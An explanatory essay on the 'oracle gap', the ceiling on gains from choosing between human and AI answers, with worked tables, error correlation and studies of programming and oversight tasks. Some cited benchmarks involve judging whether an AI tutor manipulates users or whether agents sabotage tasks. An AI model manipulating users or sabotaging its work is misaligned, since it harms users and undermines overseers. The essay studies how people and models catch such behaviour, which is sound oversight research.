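# The oracle gap as a pre-deployment test for human-AI collaboration, and how to estimate it

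## What the oracle gap is

The oracle gap is an upper limit on what a system can gain by choosing better among answers it already has. It can help a team decide whether to pay people to work with an AI model that answers some kind of question, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or which animal a photograph shows. Adding people costs money and takes time, and the combination may be no more accurate than the model alone. Before building anything, the team can count the cases where a person is right and the model is wrong. If there are almost none, and the combined system only chooses between the two answers, then no interface, training course or rule for settling disagreements will make it much more accurate than the model.

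The *reference* is the output the team would use without collaboration, normally the model's single answer, or the better of human and model where the team already has both. The *answer pool* is the fixed set of answers to choose from on each case, either one from a person and one from a model or several from the same model. The *oracle selector* is an imaginary chooser that has the answer key and picks a correct answer whenever the pool contains one, but cannot write a new one. A case is *recoverable* when the reference is wrong and another answer in the pool is right. The *oracle gap* is the oracle selector's score minus the reference's score on the same cases.

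Suppose that a person and a model answer the same 1,000 questions separately, and the team marks both against the key.

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| **AI wrong** | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The AI scores 85% and the human 80%. The oracle selector fails only on the 50 questions that both got wrong, so it scores 95%, and the oracle gap over the AI is 10 points. Those 10 points are the 100 recoverable cases. In general, when answers are simply right or wrong and the reference's own answer is in the pool,

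$$\text{oracle gap} = P(\text{reference wrong and another available answer right}).$$

So 1,000 human answers can give the team at most 100 corrections, and the team gets all 100 only if someone or something always knows whether to believe the human or the AI.

The two accuracies limit the size of the gap but do not determine it. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which derives the same identity for a pair of language models, shows that the gap cannot exceed the first model's error rate or the second model's accuracy. In the example, the smaller of these limits is the AI's error rate, 15%. The team can learn that the gap is 10 points, rather than 15 or 2, only by marking both sets of answers on the same questions.

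The gap also depends on the choice of reference. If the team currently relies on the human, the reference scores 80% and the gap is 15 points, which comes from the 150 cases where only the AI was right. Both figures are correct, but a team that already has the model would be using the wrong reference if it cited the 15 points as the case for adding people.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that computer-vision researchers frequently use "oracle" for an algorithm that uses the ground truth to make perfect predictions. The model in the example falls 15 points short of such an oracle. This gap is the model's error rate, so it would be the same however good or bad the model's partner was, or if it had no partner.

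The oracle selector is less powerful because it can only choose an answer that the person or the model has already given, so it fails on the 50 cases where neither was correct. Its gain over the model's score therefore depends on the person paired with the model.

Suppose a second person also scores 80%, but all 800 of her correct answers are among the 850 questions the model gets right. The always-right oracle still scores 15 points above the model, but the oracle selector scores 85%, the same as the model alone, so the oracle gap is zero. The team would pay for 1,000 human answers, and choosing between them and the model's answers could not correct any of the model's errors. Anyone who had estimated the oracle gap from the model's error rate would have expected up to 150 corrections.

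### Where the idea comes from

Engineers measured this limit long before language models. In the early 1990s, a speech recogniser could output an N-best list, its N highest-scoring guesses at a sentence, which a second, slower program could then rescore. In *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses* (1991), Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues found the right sentence among the top 20 guesses 98% of the time, on a test where the recogniser's first guess was right 71.3% of the time. They therefore concluded that longer lists did not justify the extra computation. Their best combination of two systems got 79.3% of the sentences right.

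Three years later, Rayner, Carter and colleagues reported the limit alongside the results of real methods in *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists*. On 1,001 spoken requests for air-travel information, they compared several ways of choosing among a speech recogniser's ten best guesses, including a hypothetical method that always chose the guess with the fewest errors. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The recogniser's first guesses had a rate of 7.4%. The best real method reduced it to 6.4%, and the hypothetical one reduced it to 3.0%. They labelled the hypothetical method "lowest WE in 10-best"; the term "oracle" came into use later.

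In speech recognition, the oracle figure is a floor rather than a ceiling, because lower word error is better. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on recognising speech from the electrical activity of facial muscles, still uses the term, defining oracle word error as the error that would remain if "a perfect judge" always picked the best candidate in the pool. That error was 9.30%, compared with 18.53% for the real system.

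Early speech results also show that a large gap can be hard to close. In *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (2000), Mangu, Brill and Stolcke used word lattices, which are networks that hold far more alternative sentences than a list can. On recorded telephone conversations, the best path through the lattice had a word error rate of 9.5%, against 38.5% for the recogniser's own choice. Their new method lowered the recogniser's rate to 37.3%, a statistically significant improvement but only 1.2 of the possible 29 points.

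The oracle's score improves almost automatically as the pool grows. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) reduced the oracle error to 0.18% by using dense lattices and adding words from outside the recogniser's vocabulary. A pool that rich holds nearly everything a caller might have said, so the oracle selector becomes in effect the always-right oracle, and the gap is again little more than the reference's error rate. A pool of two answers usually covers far fewer of the possibilities, but on a yes-or-no question two different answers cover them all.

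In 2004, Och, Gildea and colleagues used something close to the modern rule in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*. Before testing a long series of features for re-ranking candidate translations of Chinese text, they worked out how much a perfect re-ranker could gain, because re-ranking can find only what is already in the list. Their system's first choices scored 31.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the best picks from 1,024 candidates scored 45.3. Because of that result, and to keep the computation manageable, they ran their experiments on the top 1,000 candidates.

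They also found that the oracle's score depended on which human references it used to choose its translations. It reached 113% of the human translators' score when it chose with the same references that later scored it, but 88.5% when it chose with one reference and the other three did the scoring. The second figure is more believable, since an oracle that chooses with the scoring references will also exploit their accidental features. Sokolov, Wisniewski and Yvon note in *Computing Lattice BLEU Oracle Scores for Machine Translation* that finding the best path through a lattice is NP-hard for the common metrics, so researchers must approximate it. When answers are plainly right or wrong, researchers can instead read the oracle's score from a four-cell table.

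Researchers on algorithm selection use the same quantity. Their pool consists of solvers, which are programs for hard computational problems such as logical satisfiability, and the best solver varies from problem to problem. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library, defines the "virtual best solver" as one that picks the best-performing solver for each problem, and the "single best solver" as the real solver with the best overall performance. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) gives "oracle" and "virtual best solver" as synonyms. The performance gap between the virtual and single best solvers indicates the most that selection could gain, according to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), and the fraction of the gap that a real selector closes measures how well that selector performs.

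*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) describes a 2017 contest in which the virtual best solver was on average 31.8 times as fast as the single best on runtime problems. The entrants made significant gains but fell short of the virtual best. The measure remains standard. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) reports a selector that closed about 73% of the average cost gap when the solvers had ten seconds per problem. These results are more encouraging than the speech ones and suggest that a problem's features can sometimes be a good guide to which solver will do well.

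The image study by Liu and colleagues is the direct precursor of the oracle gap for a human-machine pair. They paired one human label with one machine label and counted the pair as correct if either label was. They called this "oracle mode", an upper bound on what a real system could achieve.

### The 2026 rule, and its extension to people

The phrase "oracle gap" appears in the title of a June 2026 speech-recognition paper, *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, and in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues, 2026). Crosse's group had five models that predict which students will drop out of a course, and wanted to pick the best model for each student. An oracle that always picked the best one beat the strongest single model by 9.7 percentage points on average, but none of the selectors they trained beat that model.

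*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, July 2026) applies the idea to language models and bases a deployment rule on it. A model writes five candidate answers to each question. The first is usually the reference, and some mechanism (a vote, another model, a set of software tests) then picks one of the five. Hu defines a recoverable case as one where the reference is wrong and at least one candidate is right, and the oracle gap as the difference in score between a perfect chooser and the reference. Under the rule, a team first estimates the gap on a small set of questions with known answers, and stops if the gap is small. The team checks whether its evidence is good enough to choose between candidates only if the gap is large enough. On Hu's main pools, the gap ranged from about 3 points for graduate-level science questions to nearly 12 for programming tasks.

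Two papers that report an "oracle gap" may have measured it from different starting points. Hu usually starts from the model's first answer, while Crosse and colleagues start from the best single model. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), which compares four language models at several computing budgets, also starts from the best single model. It found that the gap varies with the set-up. On a set of school mathematics problems, the gap peaked at 16.9 points at a moderate budget and fell to 3.5 points when the budget was sixteen times larger. A gap measured with last year's model or a different time limit may therefore be a poor guide to the current gap.

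In the experiments in Hu's preprint, language models wrote every answer in the pools, and software did all the choosing. Applying the rule to a person working with a model extends Hu's work, and these experiments are not evidence about people.

The same arithmetic applies to a pool of human and model answers, and no way of choosing between them can beat the oracle selector. But the pool may not stay fixed. A person who sees the model's answer may change her own or combine the two into a third. Hu separates such "repair" from selection because the oracle gap does not limit it. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) makes this difference measurable in speech recognition by dividing a correcting program's improvement by the oracle gap. A result above 1 means that the program supplied correct words that were in none of the candidates. In the running example, only repair can correctly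 answer the 50 questions that both the human and the AI got wrong.

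## The gap between one person and one model

In the running example, the human and the AI were both right on 70% of the questions, only the AI was right on 15%, only the human on 10%, and neither on 5%. For one person and one model, the team can calculate the oracle gap from these four percentages, whichever reference it uses.

| Reference | Oracle gap | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Share of questions where only the human is right | 10 points |
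| The human | Share of questions where only the AI is right | 15 points |
| The better of the two | The smaller of these two shares | 10 points |

The last row follows from the first two. Both sides get credit for the questions that both answer correctly, so if the AI is more accurate, the "only the AI right" share must be larger than the "only the human right" share. The gap over the AI is the "only the human right" share, which is the smaller of the two. If the human is more accurate, the roles swap. Shi, Christ and colleagues derive the same result in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They call the "only the human right" share the opportunity and the "only the AI right" share the risk, because a team that switches from the AI's answer to the human's gains on the first kind of question and loses on the second.

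The two accuracies determine only the difference between these shares. If the AI is 85% accurate and the human is 80% accurate, the shares could be 15% and 10%, as in the example, or 5% and 0%, as with the second person in the previous section.

It can help to write the gap over the AI as a product:

$$\text{gap over the AI} = P(\text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{human right} \mid \text{AI wrong}).$$

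In the example, the AI is wrong on 15% of the questions and the human is right on two thirds of those, which gives a gap of 10 percentage points. A person's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong is a better guide to choosing a partner for the model than her overall accuracy. Most of her correct answers are usually to questions the model has already answered correctly, where she cannot improve the result.

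### How error correlation determines the gap

The oracle selector fails only when both sides are wrong, so its gain over the better side is that side's error rate minus the share of questions that both get wrong. Let $e_H$ be the human's error rate and $e_M$ the model's. Then

$$\text{gap over the better side} = \min(e_H, e_M) - P(\text{both wrong}).$$

If the two sides erred independently, both would be wrong on a share $e_H e_M$ of the questions. Usually they do not, and the error correlation $r$ measures the departure. To calculate it, mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The covariance of the two sets of marks is $P(\text{both wrong}) - e_H e_M$, which Shi and colleagues call the excess joint error. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives $r$, and the standard deviation of a set of zeros and ones with average $e$ is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. Rearranged,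 this becomes

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + r\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}.$$

This identity holds for any pair of answerers on any set of questions. For a human who is right 82% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the product of the error rates is 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.027, and the square-root term is √(0.18 × 0.82 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.137. The gap over the AI is therefore $12.3 - 13.7r$ percentage points.

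| Error correlation | Both wrong | AI errors on which the human is right | Oracle gap over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 82% | 12.3 points |
| 0.3 | 6.8% | 55% | 8.2 points |
| 0.6 | 10.9% | 27% | 4.1 points |
| 0.90 | 15.0% | 0% | 0 points |

Both accuracies are the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 12.3 points to zero. It reaches zero before the correlation reaches 1, because the human makes more errors than the AI and so must make some of them alone. The correlation can also fall to about −0.2, where the human and the AI never err together and the gap equals the AI's full error rate of 15 points. Both limits depend on the accuracies, so two tasks with the same correlation, such as 0.6, can have different gaps.

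### Why a weaker partner can add more

The clearest demonstration is the image study by Liu and colleagues, whose "oracle mode" is the oracle selector for a pair. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Models trained on correct labels are almost perfect on these photographs, so Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 40,000 images labelled by crowdworkers, who make mistakes, and tested them on another 10,000. All thirteen classifiers, which scored between 84.5% and 90.0%, were more accurate than all three sets of human labels, which scored between 81.9% and 82.8%.

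One of the classifiers scored 84.96% alone. Paired with a human who scored 81.88%, it reached 95.82% in oracle mode, a gain of 10.86 points. Paired with a second classifier that scored 89.95%, it reached only 92.34%, about 3.5 points lower than with the human, even though the second classifier was about eight points more accurate than the human.

Liu and colleagues do not report error correlations for these pairs, but the identity gives values of about 0.11 for the classifier and the human and about 0.57 for the two classifiers. The human was right on 72% of the images that the first classifier got wrong, while the second classifier was right on only 49%. On the images that the first classifier got right, the human scored 84% and the second classifier 97%. The second classifier was therefore more accurate overall than the human only because it did better on images that the first classifier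 had already got right.

The contrast is even larger when the gap is measured from each pair's better member. The two-classifier pair had a gap of 7.38 points over its first classifier, but a team with both classifiers would use the second, which was better, and the gap over that one was only 2.39 points. In the pair with the human, the classifier was already the better member, so the gap remains 10.86 points.

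A majority vote of three human labels scored 90.97%, nine points better than the single label, but raised the oracle result only from 95.82% to 97.13%. The vote was now more accurate than the model, so the gap was measured from the vote and came to just 6.16 points. A stronger partner can raise the oracle's score while shrinking the gap, because it leaves fewer errors for the other side to correct.

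As the classifiers improved, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to their errors, from 11.4 points for the weakest classifier to 7.34 for the strongest. For each of the thirteen classifiers, the human was right on between 69% and 74% of the errors (again by arithmetic). This share may not stay constant for much better models, because the classifiers only go up to 90% accuracy and a model's last few errors may be on images that nobody can make out.

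Liu and colleagues also looked at why the partners differed so much. They sorted the images by the classifiers' confidence and found that human accuracy hardly depended on it. In a straight-line fit, human accuracy rose by only 11 percentage points from no confidence to full confidence, while the classifiers' accuracy rose by 100. People were more accurate than the classifiers on images where the classifiers had little confidence. The reverse did not hold, because images on which people took longer or disagreed with one another were also harder for the classifiers. Identical training did not fully explain the similarity among classifiers. Their judgements still matched each other more closely than they matched people's when Liu and colleagues gave them labels from different people or built them on different network designs.

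Liu and colleagues also tested a simple rule that could be used in practice: keep the classifier's answer when its confidence is high, and use the human's label otherwise. For the 84.96% classifier, this gained 5.09 of the possible 10.86 points. They chose the confidence threshold by comparing accuracies on the test images, which probably inflates the result slightly. The rule raised accuracy to only 90.05%, almost exactly what the best of the thirteen classifiers scored without a human. With that best classifier as the reference, the gap was 7.34 points and the rule gained 2.71. A team should try the best model it can get before it measures the gains from adding people.

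The photographs were small, and the classifiers had learned from faulty labels. The numbers illustrate how error correlation works but do not describe current models, whose mistakes could be either more similar to people's or less similar.

### How much people and language models err together

Several recent studies report enough data to calculate the overlap for language models. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with people recruited online. The questions tested specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, and the ability to read long texts and detect deceptive AI behaviour. The model's answer was the one it gave most often in 20 attempts, and the human answer was a majority vote. On 952 test questions, both were right on 390, only the model on 266, only the humans on 85, and neither on 211.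 The model scored 68.9%, the humans 49.9% and the oracle selector 77.8%.

The oracle gap over the model was 8.9 points, but it would have been 15.5 if the human and model errors had been independent. The humans were right on half of all the questions but on only 29% of those the model got wrong. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.28.

Some of that overlap arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the humans scored 12.5% and the model 19.3%. On Hidden Agenda, which asked them to judge whether an AI tutor was manipulating its user, both scored above 80%. Mixing the two kinds of question produces a positive correlation even if human and model errors are independent within each kind. Based on the separate scores for the eight sets of questions, this mixing alone would have produced a correlation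 of about 0.15, roughly half of that in Xu and colleagues' data. A team that handles several kinds of question should therefore calculate the four cells for each kind as well as for the total, since the people may be worth paying for on only some kinds.

Xu and colleagues' qualitative analysis also suggests that people and the model have different strengths. In transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their task, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. On questions that required a web search, people did well when one search was enough, and the model was good at combining several facts. Xu and colleagues dropped a ninth set of questions from their tests of combined answers because the model scored 98.3% on it, which meant that even a very different partner could have added at most 1.7 points.

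Shi and colleagues gathered a larger set of 3,957 items about overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Committees of three people scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's model Sonnet scored 65.3%. The committees alone were right on 12.7% of the items and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so the oracle selector scored 78.0%. Replacing Sonnet with Google's Gemini gave a similar result, with an oracle score of 76.6%.

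They also compared people with a second model as partners, as Liu and colleagues had done. On held-out test items, the error correlation was 0.41 between humans and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. With an oracle selector, human-model pairs reached 78.1% to 79.1%, and the two models together reached 74.9%. People were again the more useful partner, by three to four points, about the same margin as in the image study.

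The 12.7-point gap partly reflects how Shi and colleagues chose their tasks. They wanted tasks where a combination could help, so they screened more than forty candidate benchmarks and required a screening model to score below 70%. They most often rejected a benchmark because the model was already close to perfect on it. The result therefore shows that large gaps exist on some oversight tasks, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

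Experts may overlap less with models than crowdworkers do, though the evidence is slight. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a group of fine-tuned language models with the majority verdict of senior experts on 89 items. Both were right on 24, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The experts were right on 42% of all items and 39% of those the models got wrong, close to what independent errors would produce. The implied correlation is about 0.03, and the gap over the models is 14.6 points. With only 89 items, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2.

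The table shows these pairs alongside the two from the image study. The correlations and the "independent errors" column are calculated from the published accuracies and counts. The correlation for Shi and colleagues covers all 3,957 items, so it differs slightly from their own figure for the held-out items.

| Pair | Accuracies | Error correlation | Gap over the better side if errors were independent | Actual gap over the better side |
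|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and one person (Liu and colleagues) | 85.0%, 81.9% | 0.11 | 12.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Two classifiers (Liu and colleagues) | 85.0%, 89.95% | 0.57 | 8.5 points | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5-mini and a human majority (Xu and colleagues) | 68.9%, 49.9% | 0.28 | 15.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Sonnet and a committee of three (Shi and colleagues) | 65.3%, 62.5% | 0.39 | 21.7 points | 12.7 points |
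| Fine-tuned models and an expert majority (*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*) | 62.9%, 41.6% | 0.03 | 15.4 points | 14.6 points |

Multiplying the two accuracies together, instead of marking both sides on the same questions, would have overestimated the gap in all five cases, and by more than 70% in the two larger studies of language models. The human answers in the last three rows are also votes, and a single person would probably do worse. In Xu and colleagues' study, individuals scored 43.5% and majorities scored 49.9%.

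A second language model is cheap and often more accurate than the available people. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. This suggests that the strongest available second model may be a poor source of corrections for the first, although the paper mainly measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That measure is stricter than the error correlation, which also counts different wrong answers because the oracle selector fails on those too.

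All of these gaps assume that the human answers without seeing the model's answer. Shi and colleagues also tested people who saw Sonnet's three leading candidate answers, in random order and with a short rationale for each. Their committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But it rose on the items Sonnet had got right alone and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet had got wrong, a loss of nearly half the available corrections. These figures imply that the gap over Sonnet fell from 12.7 points to about 7, and that the error correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.62. A team that measured only the humans' overall accuracy would have missed almost all of this. The two conditions used different people, and Shi and colleagues could not confirm random assignment, so seeing Sonnet's answers may not account for the whole change.

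Xu and colleagues' study may have a milder form of the same problem. Participants could look things up with AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of the errors attributed to humans may have come from a model.

### Complementarity potential

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace the differences between human and AI errors to two sources. The two sides may have different information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical records, while a diagnostic model may have only the pixels of the scan. Or they may process the same information differently, since a model infers patterns from its training data and a person also draws on beliefs about how the physical and social world works. Either difference can make a weaker partner useful. Before it has any data, a team can therefore look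 for people who have case information that the model lacks.

They also define a quantity that is easy to confuse with the oracle gap. The *complementarity potential* is the distance between the better side's performance and perfection. They measure performance by loss, which is the size of the error on each case: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the number of pounds by which a house valuation is off. If $\ell_B$ is the loss of the side that is better overall and $\ell_W$ the loss of the other side, the complementarity potential is the average of $\ell_B$ over all cases. It has two parts:

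$$\underbrace{\text{average of }\ell_B}_{\text{complementarity potential}} = \underbrace{\text{average of }\max(0,\ \ell_B-\ell_W)}_{\text{inherent}} + \underbrace{\text{average of }\min(\ell_B,\ \ell_W)}_{\text{collaborative}}.$$

The inherent part is how much the more accurate side, person or model, would reduce its error by taking the other's answer whenever that answer is closer to the truth. The collaborative part is the error that would remain, and removing it requires an answer that neither side gave.

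Hemmer and colleagues give an example with 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, including 5 that both get wrong. The complementarity potential is the AI's 13 errors. The human is right on 8 of them, which make up the inherent part, and the other 5 make up the collaborative part. When answers are simply right or wrong, the inherent part equals the oracle gap over the better side, here 8 cases in 25, or 32 percentage points. The example is unusually favorable because its error correlation is about −0.46, which means that each side tends to be right where the other is wrong. None of the pairs in the table above has a correlation close to that.

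The full complementarity potential is the gap to the always-right oracle of the previous section, so it does not help a team choose a partner. A team deciding whether to pay for a second opinion and then choose between the two answers should look at the inherent part of the potential instead.

The collaborative part is easier to recover when answers are numerical. Suppose the AI, which is better overall, values a house £20,000 too high and a person values it £10,000 too low. Choosing the person's figure removes £10,000 of the AI's error, which is the inherent part for that house. Averaging the two figures leaves an error of £5,000, so it also recovers half of the collaborative part without any discussion. An oracle selector that can only pick one of the two figures is therefore not an upper limit on what a simple combination can achieve.

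The choice of measure also changes how successful a collaboration looks. Hemmer and colleagues extend their example to a team that works together and gets 9 of the 25 cases wrong, 4 fewer than the AI alone. They count this improvement as 31% of the complementarity potential of 13, but it is 50% of the oracle gap of 8.

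## How coverage, quality and harm turn the gap into an actual gain

The team in Hemmer and colleagues' example beat the AI by 4 cases when the oracle gap was 8. It could have done this by correcting 4 of the AI's errors and changing nothing else, or by correcting all 8 and replacing 4 right answers with wrong ones. The score is the same either way, but in the first case the team needs to find more of the AI's errors, and in the second it needs to keep more of the AI's right answers.

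Hu's preprint gives a formula that separates the two. A selector that chooses from a fixed pool can raise the score only by replacing a wrong reference answer with a right one, and can lower it only by doing the reverse. It also needs something to choose by, such as the result of running a program or a reviewer's opinion. Where it has no usable evidence, it keeps the reference answer. Its gain over the reference is therefore

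$$\text{gain} = P(\text{recoverable and evidence}) \times \text{quality} \;-\; P(\text{reference right and evidence}) \times \text{harm}.$$

*Coverage* is the share of all cases with usable evidence. Among those cases, *quality* is the share of recoverable cases that the selector corrects, and *harm* is the share of right reference answers that it replaces with wrong ones. Coverage affects the overall probability of both corrections and harmful replacements. With full coverage, perfect quality and no harm, the gain equals the oracle gap.

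Suppose the team in the running example can have a reviewer check 400 of the 1,000 questions. Of the questions she checks, she corrects 75% of the recoverable cases and overturns 5% of the AI's right answers. The team could pick the 400 questions at random, or pick those where the AI was least confident, which might include 80 of the 100 recoverable cases.

| | 400 random questions | 400 least confident answers |
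|---|---|---|
| Recoverable cases reviewed | 40 | 80 |
| Right AI answers reviewed | 340 | 280 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 60 |
| Right answers overturned | 17 | 14 |
| Gain over the AI | 1.3 points | 4.6 points |

Coverage is 40% and the reviewer is equally good in both columns, but the gain is more than three times as large when the team sends her the right questions. A single coverage figure would not show this difference, so the formula counts evidence on recoverable cases separately from evidence on right answers.

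### Why a selector can lose when the gap is positive

A rule that always takes the human's answer has perfect quality, because it corrects all 100 recoverable errors. But it also loses the 150 right answers that only the AI had, so accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. Its harm rate is 150 out of 850, or about 18%, which outweighs the perfect quality because the AI has far more right answers than recoverable errors.

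The imbalance gets worse as the reference improves. If the AI were right on 970 questions and only 20 of its errors were recoverable, a selector that replaced 5% of the right answers with wrong ones would lose about 48 and could gain at most 20. A reviewer who was useful with last year's model could therefore lower the score of this year's model, even if she is no worse at reviewing.

### Programming tasks

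Hu tested the formula mainly on answers from Qwen3.6-35B, an open language model from Alibaba. Hu generated the five-answer pools three times, with different random seeds, and used them to test several selectors, none of which had extra training.

The largest gap was on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The model's first program was correct 72.33% of the time, and at least one of its five was correct 84.07% of the time, an oracle gap of 11.74 points. Two of the selectors ran the programs, one on the public tests (the example inputs and outputs that come with a problem) and the other on tests that a model had generated. The remaining two were language models that compared the candidates, one of them from the same family as the model that wrote the programs.

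Hu's breakdown covers 2,887 results, of which 339 were recoverable and 2,089 had a correct first answer.

| Selector | Recoverable cases corrected | Right first answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 235 (69.3%) | 0 | +8.14 points |
| Same-family model | 199 (58.7%) | 98 (4.7%) | +3.50 points |
| Generated tests | 79 (23.3%) | 2 (0.1%) | +2.67 points |
| Other model-based selector | 175 (51.6%) | 118 (5.6%) | +1.97 points |

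The breakdown leaves out one result with inconsistent marking. With it included, the gain from generated tests is 2.70 points.

The same-family model and the generated tests had similar net gains. The model corrected two and a half times as many errors as the tests, but about a third of its consequential changes were for the worse, compared with only 2 of the tests' 81. A team that would be held responsible for newly introduced mistakes might prefer the tests, even though their net gain was slightly smaller.

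The percentages in the table are what Hu calls "effective" rates. They count all recoverable cases and all right first answers, including those where the selector had no evidence and fell back on the first answer, so they differ from the quality and harm in the formula. The difference is large for the generated tests. Tests existed for 77% of the problems, but at least one candidate passed them on only 36%. On the rest, the selector kept the first program, whether or not it was right.

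If the generated tests had been usable on recoverable cases as often as on the others, they would have provided evidence on about 121 of the 339 recoverable cases. Correcting 79 of those 121 gives a quality of about 65%, compared with an effective rate of 23% across all 339. The same rough calculation for the public tests, which were usable on 86% of the problems, gives a quality of about 81%. The assumption is probably wrong in detail, since tests are likely to be unusable more often on some kinds of problem, but these estimates suggest that much of the difference between the two kinds of test came from how often they could be used.

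Hu also used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure *fidelity*, the agreement between a selector's verdicts on individual candidates and the official marks. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. It is the same calculation as the error correlation, but between "this program passed the test" and "this program is correct". The public tests scored 0.825 and the generated tests 0.248.

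Fidelity describes the evidence, while quality and harm describe the choices the selector makes from it. Poor evidence usually leads to poor choices, but a cautious selection rule can limit the harm. The generated tests had low fidelity but did almost no harm, largely because the selector often kept the first answer.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) takes this caution further with a system that departs from the majority answer only when the evidence supports another answer and not the majority's. On 30 test questions, it kept the majority answer 22 times, made no right answers wrong and gained two right ones. Thirty questions are too few to show that the harm rate is zero, and four of the eight departures were newly written answers, so the system did more than select among existing answers. Still, as with the generated tests, it did little harm because it seldom departed from the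 majority.

### Mathematics and science questions

On 250 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, Hu used a stronger reference, the majority vote among the five answers. Three seeds gave 750 results. The best selector used software to group mathematically equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and then chose from the strongest group. It corrected 39 of the vote's errors and changed 4 of its right answers to wrong ones, a gain of 4.67 percentage points. The selector only counted the votes more accurately and did not check whether an answer solved the problem.

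Both model-based selectors scored lower than the majority vote on these problems. The same-family model corrected 17 of the vote's errors but replaced 41 right answers with wrong ones, which put it 3.20 points below the vote. The other selector scored 1.87 points below. Both would have scored lower than even the first answer, a weaker baseline, because the published figures imply that the vote beat it by only 1.33 points. In a separate test, a checker that tried to verify answers against the question corrected none of the vote's errors and replaced one right answer with a wrong one.

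GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, had the smallest gap of the three. The model's first answer was right in 283 of 594 results (47.64%), and an oracle selector would have got 301 right, a gap of 3.03 percentage points. When the model was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer every time. All five answers were identical in 87.5% of the pools, and only 18 of the model's 311 errors (about 6%) were recoverable, compared with 42% on the programming problems.

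Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model, had an even smaller gap of 0.67 points, and it gave five identical answers 94% of the time. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain from choosing among a model's own answers.

On GPQA-Diamond, the same-family selector corrected 5 of the 18 recoverable cases and spoiled 15 right answers, a loss of 1.68 points. The other model-based selector corrected 6 and spoiled 20, a loss of 2.36 points. Their harm rates, 5.3% and 7.1%, were not much higher than on the programming problems, where both had gained. The biggest change was that there were fewer recoverable cases. Even if the same-family selector had corrected them at the same rate as on programming, it would have fixed only about 11, fewer than the 15 answers it spoiled.

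A simpler breakdown of the result can hide this problem. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) expresses final accuracy as the oracle's accuracy multiplied by the selector's accuracy on cases where a right answer is available. On those cases, Hu's same-family selector was about equally accurate in both tasks, at 90.2% on programming and 90.7% on science. But keeping the first answer would have scored 86.0% on the programming cases and 94.0% on the science ones. The selector therefore improved results on programming and worsened them on science, which its accuracy doesn't show without that comparison.

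### How far to trust these results

Hu published several predictions before running the programming experiment, and one of them failed. Hu expected generated tests to beat the model-based selectors. The tests beat the weaker selector, but the same-family model finished 0.80 points ahead of them, a difference small enough to be chance. Hu correctly predicted that between 8% and 14% of cases would be recoverable, that public tests would beat generated ones, and that the weaker model-based selector would not come close to the public tests.

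The result for the public tests is the least likely to carry over to other settings. These tests come with each problem and show the right output for particular inputs, so they reveal part of the answer. A team that reviews loan applications or X-rays will rarely have anything similar. Hu calls the tests a "partial oracle" and treats the 8.14 points as an upper bound for diagnosis rather than a gain a team could expect in practice. Hu checked only 50 of the 1,055 problems for overlap between the public tests and those used for marking.

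Hu did not compare the selectors using the same amount of computation. Running a second model over five candidates takes computing power that could instead have gone into writing more candidates, and the preprint does not show which use is better. Hu also measured fidelity only for the two kinds of test, so it is unclear whether the model-based selectors did harm because they misjudged individual answers or because of how they compared them. The experiments exclude repair. Estimating every quantity in the formula requires a set of cases with known answers.

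The work is a preprint by a single author, and it appears to have had no replication or published reply by early October 2026. The measured rates need replicating because they come mostly from one model and three sets of questions, though the formula does not, since it only counts changes for the better and for the worse.

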